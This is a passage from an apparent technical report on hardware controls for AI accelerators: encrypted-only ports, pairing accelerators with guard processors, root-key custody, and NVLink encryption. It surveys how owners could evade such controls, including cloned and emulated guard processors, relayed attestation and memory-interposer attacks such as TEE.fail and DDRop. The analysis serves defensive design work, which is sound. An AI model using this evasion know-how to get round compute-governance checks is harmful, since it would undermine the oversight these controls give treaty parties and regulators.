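Supporters of encrypted-only mode can reply that it requires trust in only a small part of the accelerator. A cap on computation involves interpreting programs and counting operations across many chips. A refusal rule only has to decide whether to let a packet through. Let F be 1 if the fuse requires encryption, K be 1 if the port holds an approved session key, and A be 1 if the packet's authentication tag is valid. Apart from the few start-up exceptions, the port should pass a packet only when

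(not F) or (K and A)

is true. There are eight possible combinations of the three values. When F is 1, the port passes a packet in only one of them, with K and A both 1.

A circuit this simple is a good candidate for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification in every state it can reach. The industry already uses the technique for similar parts. Nertney and Mandakolathur call immutability and formal verification the foundation of a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on NVIDIA's small processors "appears to be formally verified".

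Most of the difficulty is in proving that K is 1 only when it should be. The proof has to cover the key exchange, the certificate checks, resets, every port and every route by which firmware can load a key. That is much more to verify than one line of logic, though far less than a full set of governance rules.

A proof about the design normally assumes that the circuits work correctly, and fault injection breaks that assumption. The Xbox ROM had only about 19 KB of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily, and it still failed. Designers could prove a stronger property, for example that no single fault can open a port, but two faults might still open one. Outsiders would also need to see the design to check the proof, and confirm that the factory had built the same circuit. NVIDIA could publish the refusal circuit without revealing the rest of the accelerator, and inspectors could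 compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guard processor.

Verification would still be worth the effort. A logic error in the refusal rule could let an owner unlock every accelerator of the same design with software alone, and a proof could rule out such errors. The owner would then need a stolen key, a flaw outside the proof, or a physical attack.

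## Pairing an accelerator with its guard processor

An accelerator in encrypted-only mode should open its ports only for an approved guard processor, so it needs a way to identify one. During pairing, someone stores a key or a list in the accelerator that determines which guard processors it accepts. The guard processor also has to identify the accelerator. Otherwise, an owner could connect an ordinary computer in the accelerator's place and read the model weights the guard processor sends.

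### How an NVIDIA accelerator proves its identity

NVIDIA's accelerators can already prove which chip they are. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, apparently only the SEC2 security processor can read it. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA:

1. The **root certificate** contains NVIDIA's top-level public key, which signs itself.
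2. The **model certificate** covers a model of accelerator.
3. The **provisioner certificate** covers the authority that issues identities to individual chips.
4. The **device identity certificate** covers one accelerator and the key in its fuses.
5. The **attestation certificate**, which the Device Identity Key signs, covers the key that the accelerator uses for its attestation reports.

A verifier checks the certificate chain from the device identity certificate up to the root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

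The accelerator derives its attestation key at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a firmware update changes the key. The attestation report has room for 64 hashes, and NVIDIA publishes the reference values for them.

A guard processor could run these checks in place of a cloud customer's virtual machine. It should store the device identity key to identify its accelerator, because a pairing based on the attestation key would break at the next firmware update. It could still use the attestation key at each start-up to check that the firmware version enforces encrypted-only mode.

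Checking for revoked certificates would be harder, because the guard processor would have to reach NVIDIA's service through the owner's network. The owner could block the answer or replay an old one. The guard processor would therefore have to require a recent signed answer and treat a missing one as a failed check.

### Giving the guard processor an identity

The guard processor needs its own fused key and certificates. One possible model is OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a starting point for flexHEG. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the manufacturer gives each chip an identification number, which can encode its wafer lot and position on the wafer. Anyone can copy that number, so each chip also has a secret root key from which it can derive the keys that prove its identity.

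The accelerator can check the guard processor's certificate using SPDM's optional check on the requester. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) reports that the standard has advised doing this when setting up a secure session since version 1.2.0. A valid certificate only shows which chip is on the other end, so the accelerator also needs a rule for deciding whether to accept that chip.

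### Three pairing rules

There are at least three possible rules:

- **Lifetime pairing.** The manufacturer burns a hash of one guard processor's public key into the accelerator's fuses, and the accelerator never accepts another.
- **Certified guards.** The accelerator stores an authority's public key and accepts any guard processor with a certificate from that authority.
- **Changeable list.** The accelerator stores a short list of guard processors, along with the public keys of the parties who may change it.

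No published design applies these rules to an accelerator and an external guard processor, so this comparison is an inference from similar schemes for other chips.

| | Lifetime pairing | Certified guards | Changeable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The accelerator becomes useless when its guard processor fails | Any certified spare works at once | A spare works once the signers approve it |
| Theft of one guard processor's key | Unlocks one accelerator | Could unlock every accelerator that trusts the authority | Unlocks the accelerators that list that guard processor |
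| Resale | The owner has to sell both chips together | The accelerator works with any certified guard processor | The accelerator needs approval to work with a new guard processor |
| Who can lock the owner out | Nobody through the pairing, once the chips have left the factory | The authority, by not certifying spares | The signers, by removing a guard processor or not approving a spare |

**Lifetime pairing** needs the least logic, since the accelerator only compares two hashes. Its main drawback is lost hardware. AMD's server CPUs have a milder version called Platform Secure Boot, in which fuses lock a CPU to one vendor's systems. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* warned that this would hurt the second-hand market, where people often replace a server's cheap CPU with a faster one. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes a similar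 problem with keys in fuses generally, which can turn working machines into waste because a new owner cannot take them over securely.

The cost would be lower in flexHEG's original design, which seals the accelerator and guard processor in one enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed. A data centre would then replace both chips together anyway, and could resell them as a unit.

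**Certified guards** are the easiest to repair but the most exposed to theft. Confidential computing has a similar problem, because an attacker who extracts a key from one genuine machine may be able to pass off another machine as genuine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reviews several remedies that also check who owns the machine. Intel has proposed that the owner collect an identification number from each machine and sign a certificate containing it, so that customers can accept only machines whose owner they trust. AMD has a key that ties a machine's attestation report to a particular cloud provider.

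An authority could likewise certify each guard processor for one data centre, so that a stolen key would be useless elsewhere. The authority would have to sign these certificates itself, because the owner is the adversary here. Each accelerator would also have to store which data centre it belonged to, and someone would have to update that record after a sale, which makes the rule close to a changeable list.

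**A changeable list** could use ideas from a specification by Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, for the Open Compute Project, which publishes designs for data-centre hardware. It lets the buyer of a device install a public key, after which the device runs only firmware that the buyer has signed. A second key protects the installed key from unauthorised changes. To change the installed key, the buyer can request a random number from the device and return it signed with the second key.

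For pairing, the protected item would be the list of guard processors, and the second key would belong to the signers. Each order to change the list should name the accelerator and include a fresh random number from it. Hillier and Zhang also allow a fixed value instead of the random number. This is simpler to manage, but an owner could then save an old order and reuse it after the signers had removed the guard processor it approved.

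The specification also includes a manufacturer's key that can erase the buyer's settings during a repair, in case the buyer has lost the second key. CHIPS Alliance, which is adding the scheme to its open-source security hardware, describes this as the most privileged key in the system. A manufacturer can let buyers disable it, but a buyer who then loses the second key might be left with an unusable device. If the manufacturer's key could return a paired accelerator to normal operation, whoever held it could bypass every guard processor. It should only return the accelerator to an unpaired state in which it does no work.

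Petrie and Aarne would require *k* of *n* parties to sign flexHEG's firmware updates, and the same method could protect a list of guard processors. Removing a guard processor from the list would then take *k* parties, but *n* − *k* + 1 could block a replacement by not signing. If four of five signatures are required, two parties could block every repair and gradually disable a country's accelerators as their guard processors failed. If three are required, blocking repairs takes three parties, but three could also approve a false guard processor.

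Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing one guard processor might take three signatures, while changing the list of signers might take four. The higher threshold prevents three parties from expelling the other two.

A changeable list of approved guard processors seems the best choice for accelerators with replaceable guard processors. It lets the other signers stop approving guard processors if a state openly leaves a treaty. It also means that one stolen key unlocks only a few accelerators. However, the accelerator needs more code, which someone has to verify. Removing a guard processor from the list is also difficult, because the owner can withhold the removal order from the accelerator. The signers would need approvals that expire, or some other way to make the owner install changes.

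### Accelerators diverted before pairing

The cryptographic pairing that Petrie and colleagues suggested in the interim report protects against diversion only if an accelerator is useless until it has been paired.

In Hillier and Zhang's scheme, by contrast, a device with no buyer's key runs on the manufacturer's firmware, and whoever first installs a key takes control of it. They accept the risk that the wrong person installs the first key, and rely on attestation and recovery procedures to limit the damage. If accelerators worked this way, a thief could use stolen, unpaired ones as they were or pair them with his own chip. An unpaired accelerator must therefore keep its ports closed, and pairing must require an authority's signature.

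The timing depends on how the factory builds the board:

1. A chip factory makes the wafers, each of which contains many accelerator dies.
2. The manufacturer tests the dies.
3. A packaging plant joins each good die to its memory, and the manufacturer tests the result.
4. A board factory mounts the accelerator and the guard processor on one board.
5. A server maker installs the boards and ships the server.

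Pairing with a particular guard processor can wait until step 4, when the two chips are first connected, but it should not wait longer, because the boards then leave for other companies' factories. The ports have to close much earlier. Ideally the die's circuits would treat blank fuses as "unpaired" and keep the ports closed from step 1, so that a thief who took chips between steps 1 and 4 would gain nothing. If the manufacturer instead had to burn a fuse to close the ports, any accelerator that disappeared before that step would work normally.

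Closed ports complicate testing because the manufacturer has to run each accelerator before it has its own guard processor. The test equipment could contain approved guard processors that allow only test programs.

With certified guards, the board factory would not need a pairing step. The authority's public key is the same for every accelerator, so the manufacturer could put it in read-only memory at step 1. The public keys of those who sign a changeable list could go there too, and the list would follow at step 4.

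A record of each pairing would help reveal missing accelerators. *InterPUF* (2026), a research design, ties small chips to the silicon base that connects them inside one package. For each device, a secure module at the factory signs a record that includes the identification number, wafer, lot and a statement from the tester. If 10,000 accelerators passed their final test and the pairing records covered 9,950, auditors would know to look for the other 50.

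The records would not help if a corrupt board factory paired some accelerators with false guard processors and signed for them as usual. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers, independent testing, tamper-evident packaging between factories, and close examination of a random sample. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* bad ones is

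1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If inspectors examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one bad device when there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance when there are 100. A factory could probably hide a few servers' worth of false pairings, but would be unlikely to hide enough for a large training run. The inspectors would also have to recognise a false pairing when they examined one.

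### Who should hold the root keys

Pairing relies on two root keys, which can have different holders. The guard processor uses the accelerator root to check that an accelerator is genuine. The accelerator uses the guard root to check the guard processor, or to check orders that change its list. The guard root matters more for preventing bypass, because anyone who controls it can approve a chip that enforces no rules. Someone who controls the accelerator root could certify an ordinary computer as an accelerator and use it to collect data that should stay on approved hardware.

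**The chip maker** is the simplest choice for both. NVIDIA already runs a root for its accelerators and has the factories and staff to use it. But other countries would have reason to worry, because NVIDIA profits from selling accelerators and the US government could order it to certify a false guard processor.

**A government** could hold the guard root for domestic regulation or for accelerators it allows companies to export. A treaty partner would probably not accept this, because that government could secretly exempt its own accelerators or stop certifying spares for everyone else's.

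Several parties could hold the guard root jointly, like the quorum of states that Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEG's rules. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor and place both in the same device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. In a simpler version for pairing, the accelerator would require a certificate from each bloc. Neither bloc could then approve a false guard processor alone, though either could prevent repairs.

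Joint custody seems to fit a treaty best, with the accelerator root left to the chip maker. It would still require trusting the chip maker, whose circuits and firmware would check the certificates.

### Comparing published key tables

Petrie and Aarne suggest a way to check on whoever records the keys. In their protocol for forming clusters, guard processors can look up one another's public keys in a table. Each party that monitored the factory could publish its own table, and outsiders could compare the tables. They contain only public keys, so publishing them would not help anyone impersonate a guard processor.

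Suppose three countries each have observers at the guard processor factory, and each country has a table of the processors' keys. All three tables give the same key for guard processor 301. For 302, one table has a different key, so someone either made a mistake or substituted a key. Guard processor 303 is in only one table, which could mean that one country had it made in secret. A cautious rule would accept 301 and reject the other two until the countries explained the differences.

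An accelerator could use these tables without storing them. A table of ten million guard processors, with 40 bytes for each one's number and the hash of its key, would take up 400 MB. With a hash tree, the accelerator would store only one 32-byte hash for the whole table. Building the tree means hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that a guard processor was in the table, the host would supply the processor's entry and about 24 hashes from the tree, less than 1 KB in total. The accelerator would recompute the final hash and check that it matched the stored one.

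Comparing tables can reveal a key that one party added or changed. It would miss a stolen copy of a genuine key, because that key would match in every table, and it would miss a fake guard processor that the factory had passed off as genuine to all the observers.

### Replacing a failed guard processor

Suppose a server has eight accelerators, each with its own guard processor, and one guard processor fails. The other seven accelerators can still work, but a job that uses all eight stops.

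With **lifetime pairing**, the fifth accelerator is now useless even though nothing is wrong with it, so the technician has to replace it together with its guard processor.

With **certified guards**, the technician can install any certified spare. The accelerator and its new guard authenticate each other at the next start-up, and the accelerator returns to service without involving anyone outside the data centre.

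With a **changeable list**, the repair takes a few more steps:

1. The technician installs a spare, which the accelerator does not yet accept.
2. The accelerator produces a request with its own number and a fresh random number. The technician adds the numbers of the old and new guard processors.
3. The owner sends the request to the signers by any channel, so the server itself doesn't need an internet connection.
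4. Enough signers check that the spare is genuine and sign an order to replace the old entry.
5. The accelerator checks the signatures and its random number, updates the list and accepts the spare.

This could take minutes if the signers have an automated service, or days if officials in several countries have to meet. The signers could shorten the wait by putting two or three local spares on each accelerator's list in advance. The technician could then install one immediately, but a key stolen from a spare would unlock every accelerator that listed that spare.

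Under all three rules, the other guard processors in the server may also need the replacement's public key before they can send it session keys. If they use a local table, the owner has to install a new version that includes the replacement.

One guard processor could instead serve all eight accelerators. With lifetime pairing, its failure would make all eight useless at once, but the expected loss across a large data centre is the same as with one guard processor per accelerator. If 0.5% of guard processors fail each year, a site with 10,000 accelerators and a guard processor for each loses about 50 accelerators a year. With one guard processor for every eight accelerators, the site has 1,250 guard processors. About six fail each year, so the site again loses about 50 accelerators.

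The signers or the authority also need to know what happens to the old guard processor. An owner could report working guard processors as failed, collect replacements and take the originals to a laboratory to extract their keys. With certified guards, an original would still work with any accelerator that trusted the authority. With a changeable list, the replacement order removes the original from the fifth accelerator's list, but it may still be on others. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility to be destroyed. The signers could require the old guard processor to arrive there before they approved another spare for the same site.

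## Counterfeit, cloned and emulated guard processors

An accelerator can identify its guard processor only by the messages on the wire, so an owner can try to connect something else in its place. There are at least four kinds of false guard processor, and a certificate check stops only the first. No published source appears to classify them, so this list is an inference.

| Kind | What answers the accelerator | What the owner needs | Certificate check |
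|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A chip that looks right but has no valid key | A chip in similar packaging | Rejects it |
| Clone | Another chip with a key copied from a genuine guard processor | One copied key, and a chip for every board | Accepts it |
| Emulator | Software that uses a copied key | One copied key | Accepts it |
| Remote guard | A genuine guard processor somewhere else, whose messages the host forwards | A working guard processor and a network connection | Accepts it |

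A counterfeit can present a copy of a genuine certificate, because certificates are public, but it fails when the accelerator sends it a fresh random number to sign. It might still fool an inspector who only looks at the board.

Cloned and emulated guard processors have the private key, so they pass authentication. To use 10,000 clones, an owner has to manufacture and install 10,000 chips. But an emulator is software, so the owner can run as many copies as needed and leave the genuine guard processors disconnected on their boards for inspectors to see.

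An owner might not have to open a chip to copy its key. In July 2026, someone stole about $70 million in bitcoin from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. The Hacker News reports that Galaxy Research linked the theft to a firmware error in Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin keys. The error, from March 2021, made the device generate keys with a predictable software routine instead of the chip's random number generator. Someone who knew enough about a device's state could work out its likely keys without touching it, and new firmware did not repair existing keys. If a guard processor's manufacturer made the same mistake, an owner could calculate the processor's private key, and no enclosure would prevent this.

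### Three attacks on server memory

Guard processors are not yet sold, so nobody has published an attack on one. The closest evidence on key extraction comes from server CPUs with confidential computing, which encrypt the data in their external memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated this protection several times using small circuit boards, called interposers, that fit between a memory module and its slot. The attacks also require control of the host's software, which an owner already has.

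Battering RAM, from September 2025, was the cheapest of these attacks, at under 50 euros according to KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities involved. It targeted AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, and Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects systems with DDR4 memory, the older type, and lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) adds that the researchers could falsify attestation on AMD machines. KU Leuven warned that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Intel and AMD knew in advance and planned advisories, but according to SecurityWeek they did not seem concerned because the attack needs physical access.

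The *TEE.fail* attack followed in October 2025 and worked on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. They attacked SGX and TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires a compromised operating system kernel.

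The most serious result was on Intel, where Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign valid attestation reports for unprotected software. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025, and that all three companies acknowledged the problem. A software update would not be enough, because the weakness is in the CPU's memory encryption circuits.

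*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP using parts that cost $159 per set. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer and does the rest in software. The attack makes the CPU accept out-of-date data, because server memory encryption does not check that data are the latest version. On TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

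De Meulemeester and colleagues showed the first of these results only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). They say TDX's stronger optional mode would not prevent the false attestation. They disclosed the attack to Intel and AMD before publishing it.

In DDRop, Intel's genuine software signed an attestation report that contained a wrong measurement, so the false attestation did not depend on a stolen key. A guard processor could fail in the same way if it signed a statement about firmware or settings that an attacker had altered. Keeping its key secret is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

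### Borrowed attestation

TEE.fail also exposed a weakness in how NVIDIA's attestation is combined with the CPU's. A remote customer receives one report from the CPU about the virtual machine and another from the accelerator about its own firmware and settings. The accelerator's report was not tied to the virtual machine using the accelerator, so the customer had to rely on software inside the virtual machine to pass on the report from the accelerator it was actually connected to. The customer can trust that software only if the CPU's report is genuine.

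Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The accelerator's key had not leaked, and its report was accurate. A verifier cannot prevent this by asking for a signature on a fresh random number, because an attacker can forward the number to the accelerator in the other computer.

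An owner could also relay a signature from a genuine guard processor elsewhere, if the signature proved only that such a processor was running somewhere. The signature should cover the identities of both chips and the values they exchanged to agree on the session key. SPDM's signed record of the chips' messages covers most of this, if the accelerator also requires a signature from the guard processor.

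With this binding, an owner can forward the messages but does not learn the session key. If the remote guard processor is an inline guard, every packet still has to travel to it, pass inspection and come back, so forwarding only makes the link longer and slower. A key issuer is easier to misuse because the bulk traffic does not pass through it. The owner could use a genuine guard processor in a declared data centre to start a link in an undeclared one by sending a few hundred bytes over the internet.

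Inspectors would need the same binding between each accelerator and its guard processor, because separate reports from 1,000 accelerators and 1,000 guard processors would not show that any of them were connected. Each accelerator and its guard processor should sign a record of their shared session, which the inspectors could check.

### Keeping secrets on the chip

Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all target memory outside the processor. Server CPUs depend on that memory because customers' virtual machines are large. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker encryption to Intel's move from protecting 512 MB of memory to protecting up to 1 TB.

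A guard processor has much less to keep secret. One private key, the six keys of a PCIe stream and 72 sender keys for an NVLink rack take up 32 + 192 + 2,304 bytes, or about 2.5 KB. This fits easily on the chip, where a memory interposer cannot reach it. The TEE.fail results support keeping the keys there. The researchers extracted Intel's attestation key, which is sometimes in main memory. From the AMD machine, they report taking a key belonging to a program inside a virtual machine, but not the attestation key, which AMD's security processor handles.

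An inline guard would also have to protect the traffic it had already inspected. If it briefly stored an approved command in external memory, an interposer like DDRop's might leave an older command in its place. The guard would need to keep inspected traffic on the chip or check that it was the latest version before sending it on.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from the fuses of the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, and an owner has both. The chip restricted reads of the fuses but did not properly restrict writes to them. The secret is equivalent to the one Buhren and Krachenfels extracted with voltage faults, so here too a firmware update cannot restore trust in the chip.

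XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's security processor, which relies on external memory for some of its work. An attacker who interferes with the route to that memory can obtain valid reports with false contents. A guard processor's security should therefore not depend on anything outside its own chip.

Attacking a small chip physically costs more than tapping server memory. In July 2026, the security team at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, used a laser to reset the password on a rival's wallet card, which contains a Samsung chip. The Hacker News reports that the team valued the necessary laboratory at about $250,000 and that the attacker has to cut the card open, which leaves obvious damage. The laboratory costs more than 1,500 times as much as DDRop's parts, but that price would not deter a state, which could reuse the laboratory to attack more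 chips.

### How far one extracted key reaches

*TEE Anchor* points out that a stolen CPU key remains tied to the chip named in its certificate. Likewise, someone with guard processor 301's key can pose as 301 but not as 302. The pairing rule determines how much this limits the damage.

Suppose it costs $1 million to extract a key. With one-to-one pairing, unlocking 10,000 accelerators costs $10 billion, probably far more than they are worth. With approval by certificate, the owner extracts one key, copies it into an emulator and unlocks all 10,000 for $100 each.

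Failed attempts make the difference larger. Suppose extraction works one time in ten and otherwise destroys the guard processor. With approval by certificate, the owner can practise on spares and will need ten on average to get a key that works everywhere. With lifetime pairing, each failure also leaves an accelerator useless. An owner who tried extraction on all 10,000 would unlock about 1,000 accelerators and lose the other 9,000. A company acting secretly would also find it easier to explain one missing guard processor than thousands.

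Pairing gives less protection against an attack that is easy to repeat. If a software attack like Shen and Qin's worked on guard processors, the owner could automate it and extract a different key from every board. The defender would then have to fix the flaw or replace the guard processors.

### Making a key harder to copy

The guard processor, as well as its enclosure, could have a physically unclonable function. In some kinds of memory, for example, each cell tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, every time it powers on, and the chip can derive its key from the pattern. An attacker who takes the chip apart with the power off finds no stored key. The pattern varies slightly between start-ups, so the chip also has to store data for correcting errors. If each bit were wrong 5% of the time, an uncorrected 256-bit key would come out right only about twice in a million start-ups.

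The main weakness is that the key becomes ordinary data while the chip uses it. An attacker who can read the key while it is in use can copy it into an emulator without reproducing the chip's physical variation.

Tamper sensors can wipe the key when someone opens or probes the chip. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is also building protection into its silicon for the back of the chip, where lasers and probes can often reach the circuits.

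Active sensors need power even when the board is in storage, so a battery that runs down could leave the key unprotected. The chip could instead wipe its key when the battery runs low, but some honest owners would then lose working guard processors. False alarms have the same effect. If 0.1% of guard processors wiped their keys by mistake each year, an owner with 100,000 would have to replace about 100 a year. Sensors also do not protect against software attacks, which do not physically disturb the chip.

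### Revocation and duplicate identities

If a key leaks, the authority can revoke its certificate. *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation that manages a machine do this itself, because a chip vendor may take time to act on a report. Whoever certifies guard processors should likewise be able to revoke a processor's certificate without waiting for its manufacturer.

Revoking a guard processor's key works only if someone discovers that the key was extracted, and an owner who extracted it has good reason to hide that. The owner can also block new revocation lists, so each accelerator would have to treat an old list as a failed check.

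The authority faces a harder choice when a flaw affects a whole design. The Intel machine in TEE.fail was fully up to date, so its status did not distinguish it from machines that nobody had attacked. If any guard processor of one design might have leaked its key, the authority could revoke them all, which would also stop honest owners' accelerators, or leave them in use and accept that some might be fake.

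A central record could reveal a copied key if the same identity appears in two places. If two data centres send approval requests from guard processor 301 at the same time, at least one of the requests comes from a copy. The authority could also number its approvals. Suppose someone copies the key after approval 40 and the original goes on to approval 43. If the copy then reports 40 as its latest approval, the mismatch with the authority's record reveals the copy.

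An owner can avoid both checks by retiring the original and using only one copy, or by never letting the copies contact the authority. Accelerators could do a simpler check without outside help. When two accelerators set up an NVLink connection, each could report which guard processor it uses and reject a peer that reports the same one. In a rack of 72 accelerators with one guard processor each, the owner would then need 72 different keys. But NVLink does not usually connect separate racks, so the owner could reuse the same 72 keys in every rack.

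### Checking distance and location

A timing check can show that a guard processor is nearby. The accelerator sends a random challenge and measures the time *t* until the correct reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the guard processor can be at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond. A reply within 10 nanoseconds puts it within 1.5 metres. A reply that takes a microsecond allows 150 metres, and one that takes a millisecond allows 150 kilometres.

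Firmware handles SPDM messages too slowly for a precise timing test. Both chips would need a small circuit that answers within nanoseconds, using secret values the chips agreed on during the key exchange. The test could expose a remote guard processor, and perhaps an emulator on the host, because software takes longer to reply. It would not expose a clone on the same board, which could reply as quickly as the original.

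Users of confidential computing also check machines' locations. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre or by accepting only CPUs on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* describes one such scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, in which a cloud provider certifies a second security component in each machine. These schemes suit customers who trust the provider to keep attackers away from its servers. For guard processors, the owner's certificate would prove little, so inspectors would have to certify the location themselves and return often enough to notice if someone had moved the boards.

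## Encryption through switches: hop by hop or end to end

Two accelerators in a large rack may share a session key, but they are usually not wired directly to each other. Their NVLink traffic passes through a switch chip, which either holds keys and can read the traffic or forwards it without being able to read it. This choice determines which chips a guard processor has to control.

### What the switches do

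Direct wiring works for a handful of accelerators. Directly wiring 72 would take 2,556 connections, and each accelerator would divide its bandwidth among 71 peers. VentureBeat reports 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per accelerator in NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack, so each peer would get about 25 GB/s. With switches, an accelerator can use its full bandwidth to reach any one peer. The rack's total bandwidth is 130 TB/s. The next generation, Rubin, doubles both the per-accelerator and total bandwidth.

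NVLink switches can also copy and add data. In multicast, an accelerator sends a message once and the switch delivers a copy to every receiver, so sending 1 GB to 71 peers puts 1 GB on the accelerator's own link instead of 71 GB.

Addition helps because accelerators often need the sum of what they have all calculated, an exchange called an all-reduce. Suppose four accelerators, each training on different data, calculate corrections of 1, 4, 2 and 5 to the same weight. Each sends its number to the switch, which adds them and returns 12 to all four. NVIDIA calls this feature SHARP. Without it, as Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain, partial sums travel from one accelerator to the next, and the accelerators do the additions themselves. With *n* accelerators and *S* bytes of numbers, the usual ring method makes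 each accelerator send

2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S*

bytes, which is 1.75*S* for eight accelerators and 1.97*S* for 72. With SHARP each sends only *S*.

The saving is largest when each of a model's layers is split across accelerators, because an all-reduce then follows the main blocks of every layer. NVIDIA lists multicast and SHARP among the features of its GB200 NVL72 rack. NVIDIA's communication library also relies on them, according to *NCCL Release 2.31.2*.

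### Two ways to encrypt through a switch

With hop-by-hop encryption, accelerator A shares one key with the switch, and the switch shares another with accelerator B. The switch decrypts A's packet, looks up its destination and encrypts it again for B. PCIe link streams work this way. Multicast and SHARP still work because the data are unencrypted inside the switch. But anyone who controls the switch can read the data, change them or send them to another accelerator. The switch therefore needs the same protections as an accelerator, including secure boot, protected keys and rejection of unencrypted traffic.

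With end-to-end encryption, only the accelerators hold keys, and the switch forwards contents it cannot read, as with a selective PCIe stream. The switch can still drop or misroute a packet, but a misrouted packet is useless without the key.

A switch without keys cannot correctly add the encrypted numbers it carries. Suppose A sends 3 (0011 in binary) with the keystream 1010, and B sends 5 (0101) with the keystream 0110. The switch receives 1001 and 0011, which are 9 and 3, and adds them to get 12 (1100). Removing A's keystream from this gives 6, removing B's gives 10, and removing both gives 0. None of these is the correct sum, 8, and neither authentication tag would match the switch's sum. Some ciphers allow addition on encrypted numbers, but AES-GCM does not.

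A switch can still copy data it cannot read, but this helps only if every receiver can decrypt the same copy, as in Petrie and Aarne's scheme, which uses one key per sender.

Multicast also complicates the packet counts that protect against replay. If A sends packet 8 to B alone and packet 9 to everyone, C's count will not match A's because C never received packet 8. A could include the count in each packet, but C could not then distinguish a removed packet from one that A sent only to B. A separate key and count for group messages would avoid this.

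### Counting the keys

A group of *n* accelerators needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pair keys but only *n* sender keys, so the gap widens quickly as the group grows. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell's NVLink can connect up to 576 accelerators, which would need 165,600 pair keys or 576 sender keys.

With hop-by-hop encryption, the number of link keys depends on the wiring. A rack with 18 switch chips, each linked to all 72 accelerators, would need 1,296.

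| | Hop by hop | End to end, pair keys | End to end, sender keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for 72 accelerators | 1,296 with 18 switch chips | 2,556 | 72 |
| Keys in each accelerator | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Copies of keys to deliver | 2,592 | 5,112 | 5,184 |
| Can the switch copy messages? | Yes | Not usefully | Yes |
| Can the switch add numbers? | Yes | No | No |
| What a compromised switch reveals | All the data passing through it | Addresses, sizes and timing | Addresses, sizes and timing |

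Sender keys reduce the total number of keys, but they save work mainly in encrypting group messages. Each accelerator stores about the same number of keys under either end-to-end scheme. A key issuer also delivers about the same number of copies, because each sender key goes to 72 chips and each pair key to two.

### NVLink encryption from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA's first confidential mode for Hopper did not cover traffic between accelerators. A customer could assign several accelerators to one protected virtual machine, but according to *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the accelerators had to work independently, without NVLink.

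NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, the mode for eight linked Hopper accelerators that leaves NVLink unencrypted. The accelerators and the server's four NVLink switches belong to one protected virtual machine. In its announcement, NVIDIA listed removing NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance. It also added the switches to the attestation checks. The switches are therefore trusted components, and the wires between them and the accelerators are exposed.

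A forum user asked whether a physical attack could compromise the data on those wires. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* said it could, and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It added that an attacker would probably have to modify the board, and that the probe might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would do little to stop an owner from probing its own board.

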